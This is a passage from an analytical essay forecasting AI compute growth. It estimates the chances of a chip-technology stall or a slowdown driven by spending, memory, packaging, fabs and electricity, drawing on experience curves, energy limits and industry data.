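Wright's law did only slightly better than extrapolating the trend over time, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it the true future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Nagy and colleagues had found a similar near-tie among several laws, with Wright's law slightly ahead. Differences between technologies mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law. In the hardware series, using production reduced the unexplained volatility from 0.240 to 0.226 for transistors but raised it from 0.314 to 0.364 for hard disks.

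The two methods give such similar results because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. Memory-chip production had a volatility of 0.25, but the volatility of its running total was 0.13. When cumulative production grows this smoothly, it is hard to distinguish from time as a predictor of cost. If it grows at a logarithmic rate r, Wright's law predicts a cost drift of ωr. For transistors, that is −0.849 × 0.582 = −0.494, compared with a measured drift of −0.498.

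Extrapolation on time and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes, which matters for forecasting a slowdown. Suppose chip price-performance improves 1.35× a year and the logarithmic growth rate of cumulative production then halves. Extrapolation on time still gives 1.35×. Wright's law gives the square root of that, or 1.16× a year, not far above the 1.10× that defines a hardware stall. Under Wright's law, a cut in spending would therefore slow the growth of total compute both by reducing purchases and by slowing progress in chips.

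How far to trust this depends on whether production causes the improvement. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) examines American military production in the Second World War, when demand came largely from outside the industry. Production experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If the same split held for AI chips, price-performance in the example would improve by about 1.25× a year. AI chips also share factories and methods with other chips, so cumulative production of AI chips alone may exaggerate how fast experience is growing. A fall in AI orders might therefore slow improvement less than the law implies.

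In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) prefer Wright's law for comparing policies because it makes costs depend on effort. For forecasting AI compute on its present path, extrapolating over time is simpler and about as accurate. Wright's law is more useful as a reason to link the probability of a hardware stall to that of a spending slowdown.

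### Are breaks already in the error bars?

A trend sometimes changes permanently. Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks, but they argue that the measured errors already include their effect, since several of the 53 technologies went through one. If they are right, a forecaster who widens the range to match the hindcast errors and then adds a separate stall scenario counts the same risk twice.

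The argument is sound for the kinds of break in trend that appear in the data. The fitted θ of 0.63 is much higher than the average of 0.25 for individual technologies, probably in part because it reflects some changes of trend. The errors also shrank as the window grew to 16 years, about as they would if trends were stable, so large breaks cannot have been common.

But the sample contains fewer breaks in trend than history did. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Most of the 13 probably never had a trend of improvement that could break, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. Of the remaining 53, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the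 first oil shock raised the cost of making many chemicals.

The formula also scales every error by the technology's own past volatility, so a long, smooth record produces a narrow range even just before a break. In the transistor example with θ at 0.63, the formula gives a chance of about one in 1,300 that costs fall by less than 10% a year on average over a decade. In the roadmap record, growth in a major metric ended in one of roughly five episodes. That is weak evidence about cost, but the difference between one in five and one in 1,300 is far too large for the tested error bars to cover a lasting stall.

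A short stall is different. Suppose price-performance has improved 1.35× a year for 15 years with the volatility of the transistor series, 0.24. The random walk then gives about a 10% chance that it improves by less than 10% a year on average over the next three years, with no break at all. If the volatility is only 0.12, the chance is about 1%. A forecaster should therefore calculate what the baseline already implies before adding a scenario. If the baseline gives a stall a probability of b and all the evidence together supports p, the separate scenario should get a weight of

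w = (p − b) / (1 − b)

With p at 20% and b at 10%, w is 11%. Giving the scenario the full 20% would raise the total chance of a stall to 28%.

If a forecaster adds a stall scenario, the baseline should describe only futures without a lasting break, so a θ near 0.25 seems more suitable than the widened value of 0.63. Without a stall scenario, 0.63 is the safer choice.

Forecasters can also expect a trend to end too soon. Energy modellers often assumed that solar costs would stop falling at some floor, but costs repeatedly fell below it. According to Way and colleagues, 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020 had solar system costs falling by 2.6% a year on average, and all by less than 6%, while actual solar costs fell by 15% a year. They know of no evidence for such floors. A stall scenario for chips should therefore be based on a specific obstacle or on how often comparable trends have ended,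 because a general feeling that the trend cannot last has a poor record.

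## Estimating the chance of a stall in chip technology

Chip progress stalls only if several sources of improvement weaken at once. The main sources for AI chips are denser transistors, larger packages, specialised circuits, number formats with fewer bits, faster memory and lower energy use per operation. The table compares Nvidia's H100 from 2022 with its Rubin chip from 2026. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports the chip's 336 billion transistors in *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* and its power draw of about 1.8 kW in *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*.

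| Source | Gain from H100 to Rubin | Main limit | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per die | 2.1× | Size of transistors and wires | About 2× from stacking, plus small steps |
| Dies per package | 2× | Heat and cost | 5× by 2028, with little gain per dollar |
| Specialised circuits | 2.1× as many 8-bit operations per transistor | Control logic | Less than 10× |
| Fewer bits | 2×, from 8 bits to 4 | Accuracy | One or two more halvings |
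| Memory bandwidth | 5.7× | Heat and cost of stacked memory | Unclear |
| Operations per joule | 1.6× at 16 bits, 3.4× at 8 bits | Wires and voltage | Perhaps 130×, very uncertain |

The gains in the top four rows multiply to about 18×, which is the ratio of Rubin's 4-bit speed to the H100's 8-bit speed. Buyers benefit from some of these gains more than others. A second die adds cost as well as speed, so it does little for price-performance.

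Transistor density is now growing slowly. According to Converge Digest, TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, will fit 20% more logic into the same area than the 2 nm process of 2025. That is about 6% a year, compared with about 41% a year if density doubled every two years. One large step remains, stacking the two types of transistor in a logic circuit on top of each other. Constantin estimates in *The Transistor Cliff* that this could double density. Shilov (2026) reports in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* that the research institute imec expects stacking to become viable at the "0.7 nm" generation, on a roadmap that runs to "0.3 nm" in 2038.

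Packages are growing much faster. TSMC (2026) reports that it already makes packages 5.5 times as large as the area a lithography machine can print at once. It plans a package for 2028 that is 14 times that area, with about ten large compute dies.

There is less room for further gains from shorter number formats. Halving the bits in each number halves the data a chip has to move and, in the ideal case, cuts the energy of a multiplication to a quarter. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes methods that store a model's weights in three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. The values a model computes from those weights are harder to store in so few bits, because in large models a few of them are about a hundred times larger than the rest. Only two halvings remain from four bits to one, and even the first may reduce accuracy too much.

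Memory bandwidth has improved quickly, but by less than the 8.8× gain in 8-bit speed. This matters because a model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it generates text. Patel and Singh also put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Faster arithmetic therefore helps less and less unless memory keeps up.

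### From a physical limit to a range of dates

If a quantity can still improve by a factor H, and improves by a factor g each year, it reaches its limit after

T = ln H / ln g

years. Both H and g are uncertain. The chance of reaching the limit within t years is the chance that H is smaller than g^t, averaged over the plausible values of g.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated H for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. Such chips use most of their energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. The energy per operation is therefore roughly

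E = N × (Q + C × L × V²)

where N is the number of transistors that switch per operation, each charging about one wire, Q is the energy lost per switch, C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is its average length and V is the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each input a wide range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and drew random values from these ranges. The typical result was 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. Converted to 16-bit arithmetic, this was about 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

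Rubin performs about 2.2×10^12 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1.4×10^12 for the H100, so about 130× of improvement remains before the limit. The next table converts this into dates, assuming a lognormal distribution for the limit. The rate of 1.4× a year is the trend in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Ho and colleagues cite a slower rate of about 1.3× a year, a doubling every 2.7 years. The rate of 1.2× allows for the weak recent gains at 16 bits, which averaged about 1.12× a year from the H100 to Rubin.

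| Efficiency gain per year | Median date of the limit | Chance by 2031 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2041 | 2% | 17% |
| 1.3× | 2045 | 1% | 8% |
| 1.2× | 2053 | 1% | 3% |

If the three rates are equally likely, the chance is about 1% by 2031 and 9% by 2036. However, progress can stall well before it reaches a physical limit, and this method can underestimate that risk because slower growth puts the limit later. In the last row, the limit is decades away, but efficiency is already improving at little more than half its usual logarithmic rate.

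The result also depends heavily on optimistic inputs. The least favourable values for wire length and voltage come from the industry's 2022 roadmap, which projected little improvement in either by 2037 and none in capacitance. With those values and a mid-range 300 switches per operation, the limit falls to about 2.4×10^14 4-bit operations per joule. That is only about 12 times what Rubin achieves at 4 bits, and chips would reach it in 2034 if efficiency grew 1.4× a year. The limit depends far more on whether engineers can lower the voltage and shorten the wires than on the thermodynamic minimum for a switch, which accounts for almost none of the energy per operation.

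An energy limit would not immediately stop price-performance from improving. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, compared with $30,000 for the chip. If energy use per operation stopped falling, cheaper chips could still cut the total cost, but by no more than a factor of 11.

### A forecast of when GPU gains would end

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates more directly when progress will end. It covers 1,948 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, whose speed depended mainly on transistor size and the number of processor cores. It extrapolates both trends and sets a limit on each. Transistors would stop shrinking at between 0.7 and 3 nm, with a median date of 2030. Designers could then keep adding cores until about 2033 by using fewer transistors for each. Speed would level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15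 operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Rubin already performs 1.3×10^14 operations per second at 32-bit precision, just inside that range. Its specialised tensor circuits also perform 3.5×10^16 4-bit operations per second, about 270 times as many. The forecast may be right about 32-bit speed and still be little use for predicting AI computing power, because the model left out the tensor circuits and short number formats that produced most of the later gains.

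The transistor limit is also weak because Epoch AI used the names of process generations to approximate transistor size. It set a median limit of 1.5 nm, which TSMC's "1.4 nm-class" A14 process would pass in 2028, even though A14's real features are much larger than its name suggests. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) describes the process as ready for designers. Epoch AI also acknowledged that its model ignored stacked chips. In the LessWrong comments on *Predicting GPU performance*, one of the forecasters expected progress to "slow down a bit" rather than stop. That seems to fit the evidence better than the model's flat line.

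### Is progress already slower than Moore's law?

Chip technology is probably stalling by the original measure. Constantin (2023) writes that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a retrospective on a 2021 forecast, finds that density is below its earlier trend and that the latest gain for on-chip memory was just under 20%. It also reports that the industry roadmap has delayed a half-pitch of 8 nm from 2028 to 2033.

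If process technology were the only remaining source of gains, price-performance would at best grow slightly faster than the 10% a year that defines a stall. A14 offers 20% more logic and up to 15% more speed, which together give at most 1.38× in three years, or about 11% a year. This assumes that a wafer costs no more than before and that engineers can remove the extra heat.

The usual reply is that architecture and packaging have taken over as the main source of improvement. Nvidia says it designs chips, networks, power supply and cooling together, treating the whole data centre as the unit of compute. It expects Rubin to generate text on one large model at a tenth of Blackwell's cost. That improvement is far larger than the gain in raw speed, but the figure is Nvidia's own and comes from a favourable workload.

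Purchase data show no clear slowdown through 2025. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, so a chip gets no credit for running twice as fast on numbers half as long. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is also close to 49% growth a year.

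Price-performance has not stalled, and slow growth in density is weak evidence that it soon will. But the gains that replaced density growth are partly one-time. Designers can move from 8 bits to 4 only once, and there is a limit to how much overhead they can remove. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses roughly ten times as many transistors for a 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need, and some of the extra transistors are control logic that any usable chip must have.

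Lower profit margins could also keep price-performance rising for a while. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays close to production cost while Nvidia's customers pay a large margin. If competition removed a gap of that size, the gain would equal almost three years of growth at 1.4× per year, without any technical progress.

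### Earlier announcements of the end

People have announced the end of chip progress for decades. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* collects examples from a 2014 industry meeting. Experts had declared optical lithography finished in 1977 and again in 1986, but it was still in use in 2014. A chart from around 2004 showed the share of working chips falling with each generation, but manufacturers later made 28 nm chips with good yields. Optimists have been wrong too, including Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, who in 2002 expected 30 GHz processors by 2010.

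Later announcements of the end of Moore's law had a better physical basis. In *The End of Moore's Law*, Brooks declared the law over after about fifty years. He compared a digital signal to a pile of sand that engineers had kept halving until only one grain remained. But transistor density kept rising. The H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, about 50% more than the A100, released two years earlier.

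Constantin forecast in 2023 that if memory bandwidth limited training, compute could grow only 3× by 2030, and a model like GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Constantin assumed that bandwidth would keep growing about 30× every 20 years, which is less than 3× in six years. It grew more than 9× in the six years from the A100 to Rubin. Constantin also cited a prediction that lithography would reach its limit around 2029. TSMC can still move to a finer version of EUV lithography, and plans to start using it in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*.

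Some forecasts that sound pessimistic are close to the historical trend. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expected hardware to improve by no more than about 100× in 15 years because transistors had no real successor. That limit works out at 1.36× a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's long-run trend for price-performance.

This record is a reason to discount warnings that rest on a single obstacle, because engineers usually found a way around it. Such warnings still deserve some weight, because clock speed did stop rising and we would expect a long series of false alarms before a correct one.

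### Abrupt stall or gradual decay

A forecaster also has to choose how progress would end. Parsa, Han and Choi (2026), in *Can the Cloud Drive?*, needed a forecast of GPU speed for a study of self-driving cars, and let the yearly growth rate decay towards a floor:

r(t) = r_floor + (r_start − r_floor) × exp(−λt)

They started from growth of 64% a year in 2025, set the floor at 10% and chose λ = 0.15, so the excess over the floor halves every 4.6 years. The table shows results for different floors, along with two simpler paths for comparison.

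| Path from 2025 | Speed in 2030 | Speed in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay to a floor of 0% | 6.3× | 27× |
| Decay to a floor of 10% | 7.0× | 56× |
| Decay to a floor of 20% | 7.8× | 113× |
| 64% a year until 2030, then no growth | 12× | 12× |
| 64% a year throughout | 12× | 1,670× |

The floor hardly matters for a five-year forecast, but it changes the 15-year result by a factor of four. Five or six years of data provide almost no information about it, so the long-range forecast mostly reflects what the forecaster assumed. If price-performance followed the same curve, assuming a floor of 10% would rule out a stall, while assuming a floor of zero would produce one from about 2037.

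The starting rate is doubtful too. Parsa and colleagues give Nvidia's 2025 chip a 16-bit speed of 3,750 teraFLOP/s. Nvidia lists Rubin at 4,000, only 7% more, whereas the model predicts about 60% growth in the first year. Either the 2025 figure is too high or growth at 16 bits has already slowed sharply.

Growth in overall price-performance seems more likely to slow gradually than to stall abruptly. Progress in a single component can change suddenly, as it did for clock speed. Improvement in main memory density also slowed quite suddenly, to about 2× a decade. But components reach their limits at different times, so their combined growth tends to fade gradually. The main exception would be a shared obstacle such as heat, which limits stacked transistors, large packages and memory all at once.

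It seems reasonable to put the chance of a lasting stall at about 10% by 2031 and 25% by 2036, not counting the short lulls that the baseline already produces. The energy calculation alone gives only 1% and 9%, but it assumes that progress continues up to the limit. In the roadmap record, growth in a major metric ended in about one of five episodes, and price-performance should be less likely to stall than any single metric because its growth has several sources. But growth in density has already slowed, and the gains from shorter numbers are running out. The figure for 2031 is lower mainly because chip makers have already scheduled new processes and larger packages through 2029. Both estimates are judgments, and half or double either figure would be defensible.

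### What a stall would do to total compute

Suppose total compute grows 2.5× a year, of which chip price-performance contributes 1.4×. Growth in spending contributes the remaining 2.5/1.4, or about 1.79×. If price-performance growth falls to 1.1× and spending growth holds, total compute grows 1.79 × 1.1, or about 2.0× a year. Over five years, compute then increases 29-fold instead of 98-fold, which is a large loss but not a slowdown as defined here.

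Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grew only 6% a year between early 2023 and mid-2024. That is slow enough to count as a stall, but it didn't last long enough. Sales of computing capacity still surged in 2023, and Blackwell chips later ended the slowdown. Buyers can therefore make up for a pause in chip progress by spending more, but this was easier then because AI spending was much smaller.

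Spending growth might not hold, because worse chips weaken the case for buying them. The effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which buyers increase the amount of compute they buy when its price falls by 1%. If everything else stays the same, total growth in the stall is

2.5 × (1.1/1.4)^ε

| Elasticity ε | Spending growth per year | Total compute growth per year |
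|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.2× |
| 1 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1.5 | 1.6× | 1.7× |
| 2 | 1.4× | 1.5× |

With an elasticity above about 1.85, the stall alone would cause a slowdown. Nobody knows the elasticity for AI chips. It could be high if many uses of AI become profitable only as compute gets cheaper, and low if a few companies are racing each other and will pay whatever chips cost. The calculation also leaves out electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts efficiency gains at roughly 40% a year. Without them, compute growth of 2.5× a year would require power to grow 2.5× a year instead of 1.8×.

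Companies replace AI chips after a few years partly because newer ones make them obsolete, so in a stall each chip would earn money for longer and buyers would have less reason to wait for the next generation. This benefit to buyers probably offsets only part of the damage, so a slowdown is still more likely if chips stall than if they don't. A forecast that treats the two as independent will give too little probability to the lowest outcomes.

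## Estimating the chance of a slowdown from money, factories, memory or power

Even if chips improve on schedule, growth in total compute will slow if companies buy too few of them. To stay on the 2.5× trend, spending and electricity must each grow about 1.8× a year.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft do much of the spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned capital expenditure for 2026 at $720 to $740 billion. Some of that is unrelated to AI, but the total is a convenient index. The table starts from $730 billion and assumes that chips keep improving 1.4× a year.

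| Spending in 2031 | Spending growth per year | Compute growth per year | Compute sold in 2031, relative to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 trillion | None | 1.4× | 5× |
| $1.4 trillion | 13% | 1.6× | 10× (threshold for a slowdown) |
| $4 trillion | 41% | 2.0× | 29× |
| $13 trillion | 79% | 2.5× | 98× (on trend) |

A slowdown therefore means that spending does not double within five years. Staying on trend would take $13 trillion a year, more than a tenth of today's world economy. Both are possible, but much of the probability should go to outcomes in between, with growth of around 2× a year.

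### Money

The four companies are still spending more each quarter. According to Fitzgerald, they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance leaves about the same amount for the fourth quarter, so growth would pause if they kept to it. They may well exceed it, since their plans have already grown from about $640 billion in January. Microsoft lowered its budget by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers had delivered computing capacity late. According to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results, the industry expects spending of about $1.3 trillion in 2027. That is 1.8 times the 2026 figure, which would keep spending on trend for another year.

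More of this money now has to come from outside the companies. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at the four companies and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while cash from their operations had grown about 23% a year. On those trends, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, 王 reports, Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than its operations brought in, Google's parent Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Together the four were $26 billion short, so the forecast was about right. Alphabet and Meta fell short a few quarters earlier than their own trends implied, though a $5.2 billion EU fine explains part of Alphabet's gap.

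To estimate when money will run short, a forecaster can extend the trends in expenditure and operating cash and ask who would cover the gap. If both start at $730 billion in 2026, the gap is about $340 billion in 2027, $1 trillion in 2028 and $2.2 trillion in 2029. If nobody covered it and spending grew only as fast as operating cash, compute would grow about 1.7× a year (1.23 × 1.4), which is well below trend but just above the threshold for a slowdown.

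Lenders have been willing so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. The chip supplier Broadcom agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of this debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the backed debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without backing, which also ranks last for repayment. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies. Both can be right, because smaller companies probably find it harder to borrow. Neither view is much help in forecasting 2028, when the gap would be 20 times Anthropic's $50 billion.

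Eventually AI revenue has to pay for all this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Growth may have slowed within the year, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. The paper also cites an estimate of almost $200 billion a year for all generative AI, about a quarter of what the four big companies spend.

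That ratio improves only if revenue grows faster than spending, which must grow 1.8× a year to stay on trend. If revenue triples each year, it will overtake on-trend spending in 2029, at $5.4 trillion against $4.2 trillion. If it doubles each year, it will reach only $1.6 trillion in 2029, and investors would have to believe in much larger returns later. Two or three quarters of revenue growth below 1.8× a year would be one of the clearest warnings of a slowdown. Demand does not look weak yet. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that the number of tokens (pieces of text) that AI systems process has grown about 10× a year, while the capacity to process them has grown 3.4×. The demand figure is a rough proxy because it covers models of very different sizes.

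### The lead-time argument

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that investment would slow even if investors stayed optimistic, because larger projects take longer. The argument has four steps:

1. Returns are uncertain and the sums are huge, so investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold one, see what it earns, and then decide on the next.
2. They can judge the returns only after a project is running. The wait between planning and use is the lead time.
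3. Larger expansions need things that take longer to build, so the lead time grows with scale.
4. Each round of investment therefore starts later than the trend implies, and the delays accumulate.

Epoch AI supported the third step with estimates of what a laboratory needs at each scale.

| What the laboratory has to do | Investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
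| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Have a chip factory greatly expanded | $30 billion | 2 |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Building a chip factory takes about a thousand times as much investment as buying chips and has a lead time four years longer, so each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly one year. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2× a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035 to account for the longer lead times.

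The five-year delay depends heavily on how the delays accumulate. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps. If each step took one extra year, the cluster would be less than two years late. If the first step took one extra year and the next took two, it would be 2.6 years late and arrive in about 2033. Even if it arrived in 2035, investment would grow about 1.5× a year and, with better chips, the laboratory's compute would grow about 2.1× a year, compared with 3× on the original trend. That is two-thirds of the original logarithmic rate, so the average over the decade would not count as a slowdown here.

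Epoch AI gave reasons to think the delay could be shorter. Investors might learn to predict returns from benchmarks without waiting for a product. Developers can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days rather than the typical one to two years, and they can apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI allowed that a tenfold increase might add only four months "instead of 8 months", although its main estimate elsewhere is a year. The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

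#### What happened next

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025. At the old trend of 2.2× a year, it would have spent $35 billion in 2026, or about $29 billion if each tenfold increase took a year longer. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The power capacity of its data centres had tripled twice, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9. Investment by the large cloud companies also kept pace with an earlier projection, quadrupling since GPT-4's release in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

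In its first year, the forecast was wrong about OpenAI, the company it used as an example. But OpenAI mostly rents its compute and could expand by taking a larger share of what others had built. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Revenue also grew so fast that investors soon had evidence of returns.

A buyer can outgrow its suppliers until its share of their output reaches some ceiling. If the share is now s and cannot exceed s_max, the time left is

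T = ln(s_max / s) / ln(g / q)

where g is the yearly growth factor of the buyer's needs and q is that of total supply. With a 20% share, a ceiling of 80%, laboratory growth of 4× and world growth of 3×, T is 4.8 years. After that, the two laboratories can grow no faster than chip production. The lead-time argument should apply with more force then, because further growth will require new factories. It seems right to keep the argument but date its main effect to the end of the decade.

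### Continuation to 2030 or a slowdown after 2028

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is more optimistic. It expects the compute used in the largest training runs to keep growing 4× to 5× a year and reach about 10^29 FLOP in 2030. The cluster needed for such a run would cost about $200 billion. The report bases this forecast on trends that have lasted since 2010, revenue growth that would justify the cost, and clusters that companies had already planned for 2028. It examines investment, data, chips and power, and finds that none of them clearly stops growth before 2030. It names a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

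Vladimir Nesov, a writer on LessWrong, argued in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that funding would be the first limit on growth in AI computing power. The best training system of 2024 cost $4 to $5 billion, including its buildings, and one due in 2026 would cost $22 to $28 billion, so costs were growing about 2.35× a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If spending then stopped growing, the compute of the largest system would grow only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4× a year instead of 3.55×. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase he expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years.

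Much of the disagreement about cost comes from how fast the purchase cost of leading clusters is assumed to grow. Epoch AI puts the growth at 1.9× a year, and Nesov puts it at 2.35×. Starting from $25 billion in 2026, a leading cluster would cost about $330 billion in 2030 at Epoch AI's rate and about $760 billion at Nesov's.

Two readers of Nesov's essay objected. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, making data centres 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would be worth less than three years of growth at 1.4×. The other expected chip production to keep growing 1.3× a year and chips to improve 1.2× a year, for total growth of 1.56× a year. That is faster than Nesov's 1.4× but still slightly below the threshold for a slowdown in total compute.

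Events since then favour a later date than Nesov's. A $140 billion system would cost about a tenth of what the industry expects four companies to spend in 2027 alone, and AI revenue has grown faster than in either forecast. But he is still right that once spending stops growing, compute can grow only through better chips, which improve too slowly to prevent a slowdown. *AI in 2030* makes a good case that the trend can physically continue, but doesn't show that it probably will. A slowdown would also matter for AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* projects that if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete will too.

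### Packaging, memory and chip factories

Physical supply already limits sales. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins this memory to the processor, limited AI chip production in 2025. Processor dies were not scarce.

Memory looks like the tighter of the two now. SK Hynix, one of the largest makers, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 and has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity in long-term contracts (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). Its chief executive predicted in July that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026). Samsung and SK Hynix are investing more, but new capacity is slow to arrive because manufacturing has become more complex (Wang, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag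 on for years*, 2026).

These companies profit when customers fear a shortage, so their forecasts need some discounting. In July investors were worried about a glut by 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also describes a risk of overcapacity after the current shortage. Memory will probably stay scarce if AI spending keeps growing 1.8× a year, but if spending levels off, the factories now under construction could produce far too much.

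A shortage limits compute by raising prices as well as by reducing supply. Memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If memory prices rose by half, component costs would rise by about 32%. A proportional rise in chip prices would cancel most of a year's gain in price-performance.

Factories for processor dies have more room, because AI can take capacity from phones and computers. One of Nesov's readers estimated in 2025 that AI used 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity, and that AI chip production was growing about 1.65× a year. If total capacity grows 1.2× a year and AI can take at most half of it, the formula for T gives five to seven years, or 2030 to 2032. Another reader expected the limit around 2028. A new factory takes four to five years, so companies would have to start building very soon to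 relieve a shortage in 2031. For the same reason, a forecaster can put a rough ceiling on chip output through 2029 by adding up the capacity of factories already operating or under construction.

### Electricity, permits and local opposition

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents running on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and that up to about 16 million were working worldwide. If the rest used the same amount of power per H100-equivalent, AI used about 18 gigawatts in total. Older chips need more power for the same speed, so this estimate could easily be off by a third. If power use grew 1.8× a year, AI would need another 14 gigawatts in 2026, 46 in 2028 and 150 in 2030, bringing the total to nearly 340 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

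This is far above most projections. *AI in 2030* projects that AI's electricity use will grow 1.6× a year to 1.2% of world demand in 2030, or to 2.4% (640 terawatt-hours) in a faster case. But 18 gigawatts running continuously already use about 160 terawatt-hours a year. If that use grows 1.8× a year, AI would pass 640 terawatt-hours in 2028 and use roughly a tenth of the world's electricity by the end of 2030. The conclusion in *AI in 2030* that power need not stop growth before 2030 therefore rests on too low a starting point, at least for total compute.

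The Information cites a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030. If all of that went to AI, AI's power supply would grow about 1.5× a year and its compute 2.2×. Power alone would cause a slowdown only if supply grew by less than about 13% a year. Electricity is much more likely to hold compute growth somewhat below trend than to reduce it to 1.6× a year.

Large power plants have taken two to six years to build in the United States. Solar panels with batteries, and gas turbines that do not connect to the grid, are faster to build, and developers can spread one training run over several sites. But data-centre developers lack land that already has a large power connection and permits. Anthropic's data-centre debt covers five such sites, totalling 1.4 gigawatts. Counting sites with a secured connection or their own generators gives a better estimate of when power will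 limit growth in computing power than counting announced projects, some of which nobody will build.

Local opposition and permit rules reduce the number of usable sites. If opponents block a share f of planned capacity and developers cannot replace it, compute falls behind its trend by

delay = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln g

years, where g is compute's yearly growth factor. Blocking a third of all capacity costs about five months at 2.5× a year. The damage happens once if f stays constant and becomes a slower growth rate only if f keeps rising. Scattered local refusals are therefore a minor risk to the global total. A national limit on construction would be more serious, because developers could not avoid it by moving to the next county. Long reviews can also do harm: US federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average from 2010 to 2018, according to Epoch AI.

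### Combining the constraints

The dates below are judgments based on the evidence above, assuming that demand stays on trend.

| Constraint | Growth needed to stay on trend | Time to expand supply | When it is most likely to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
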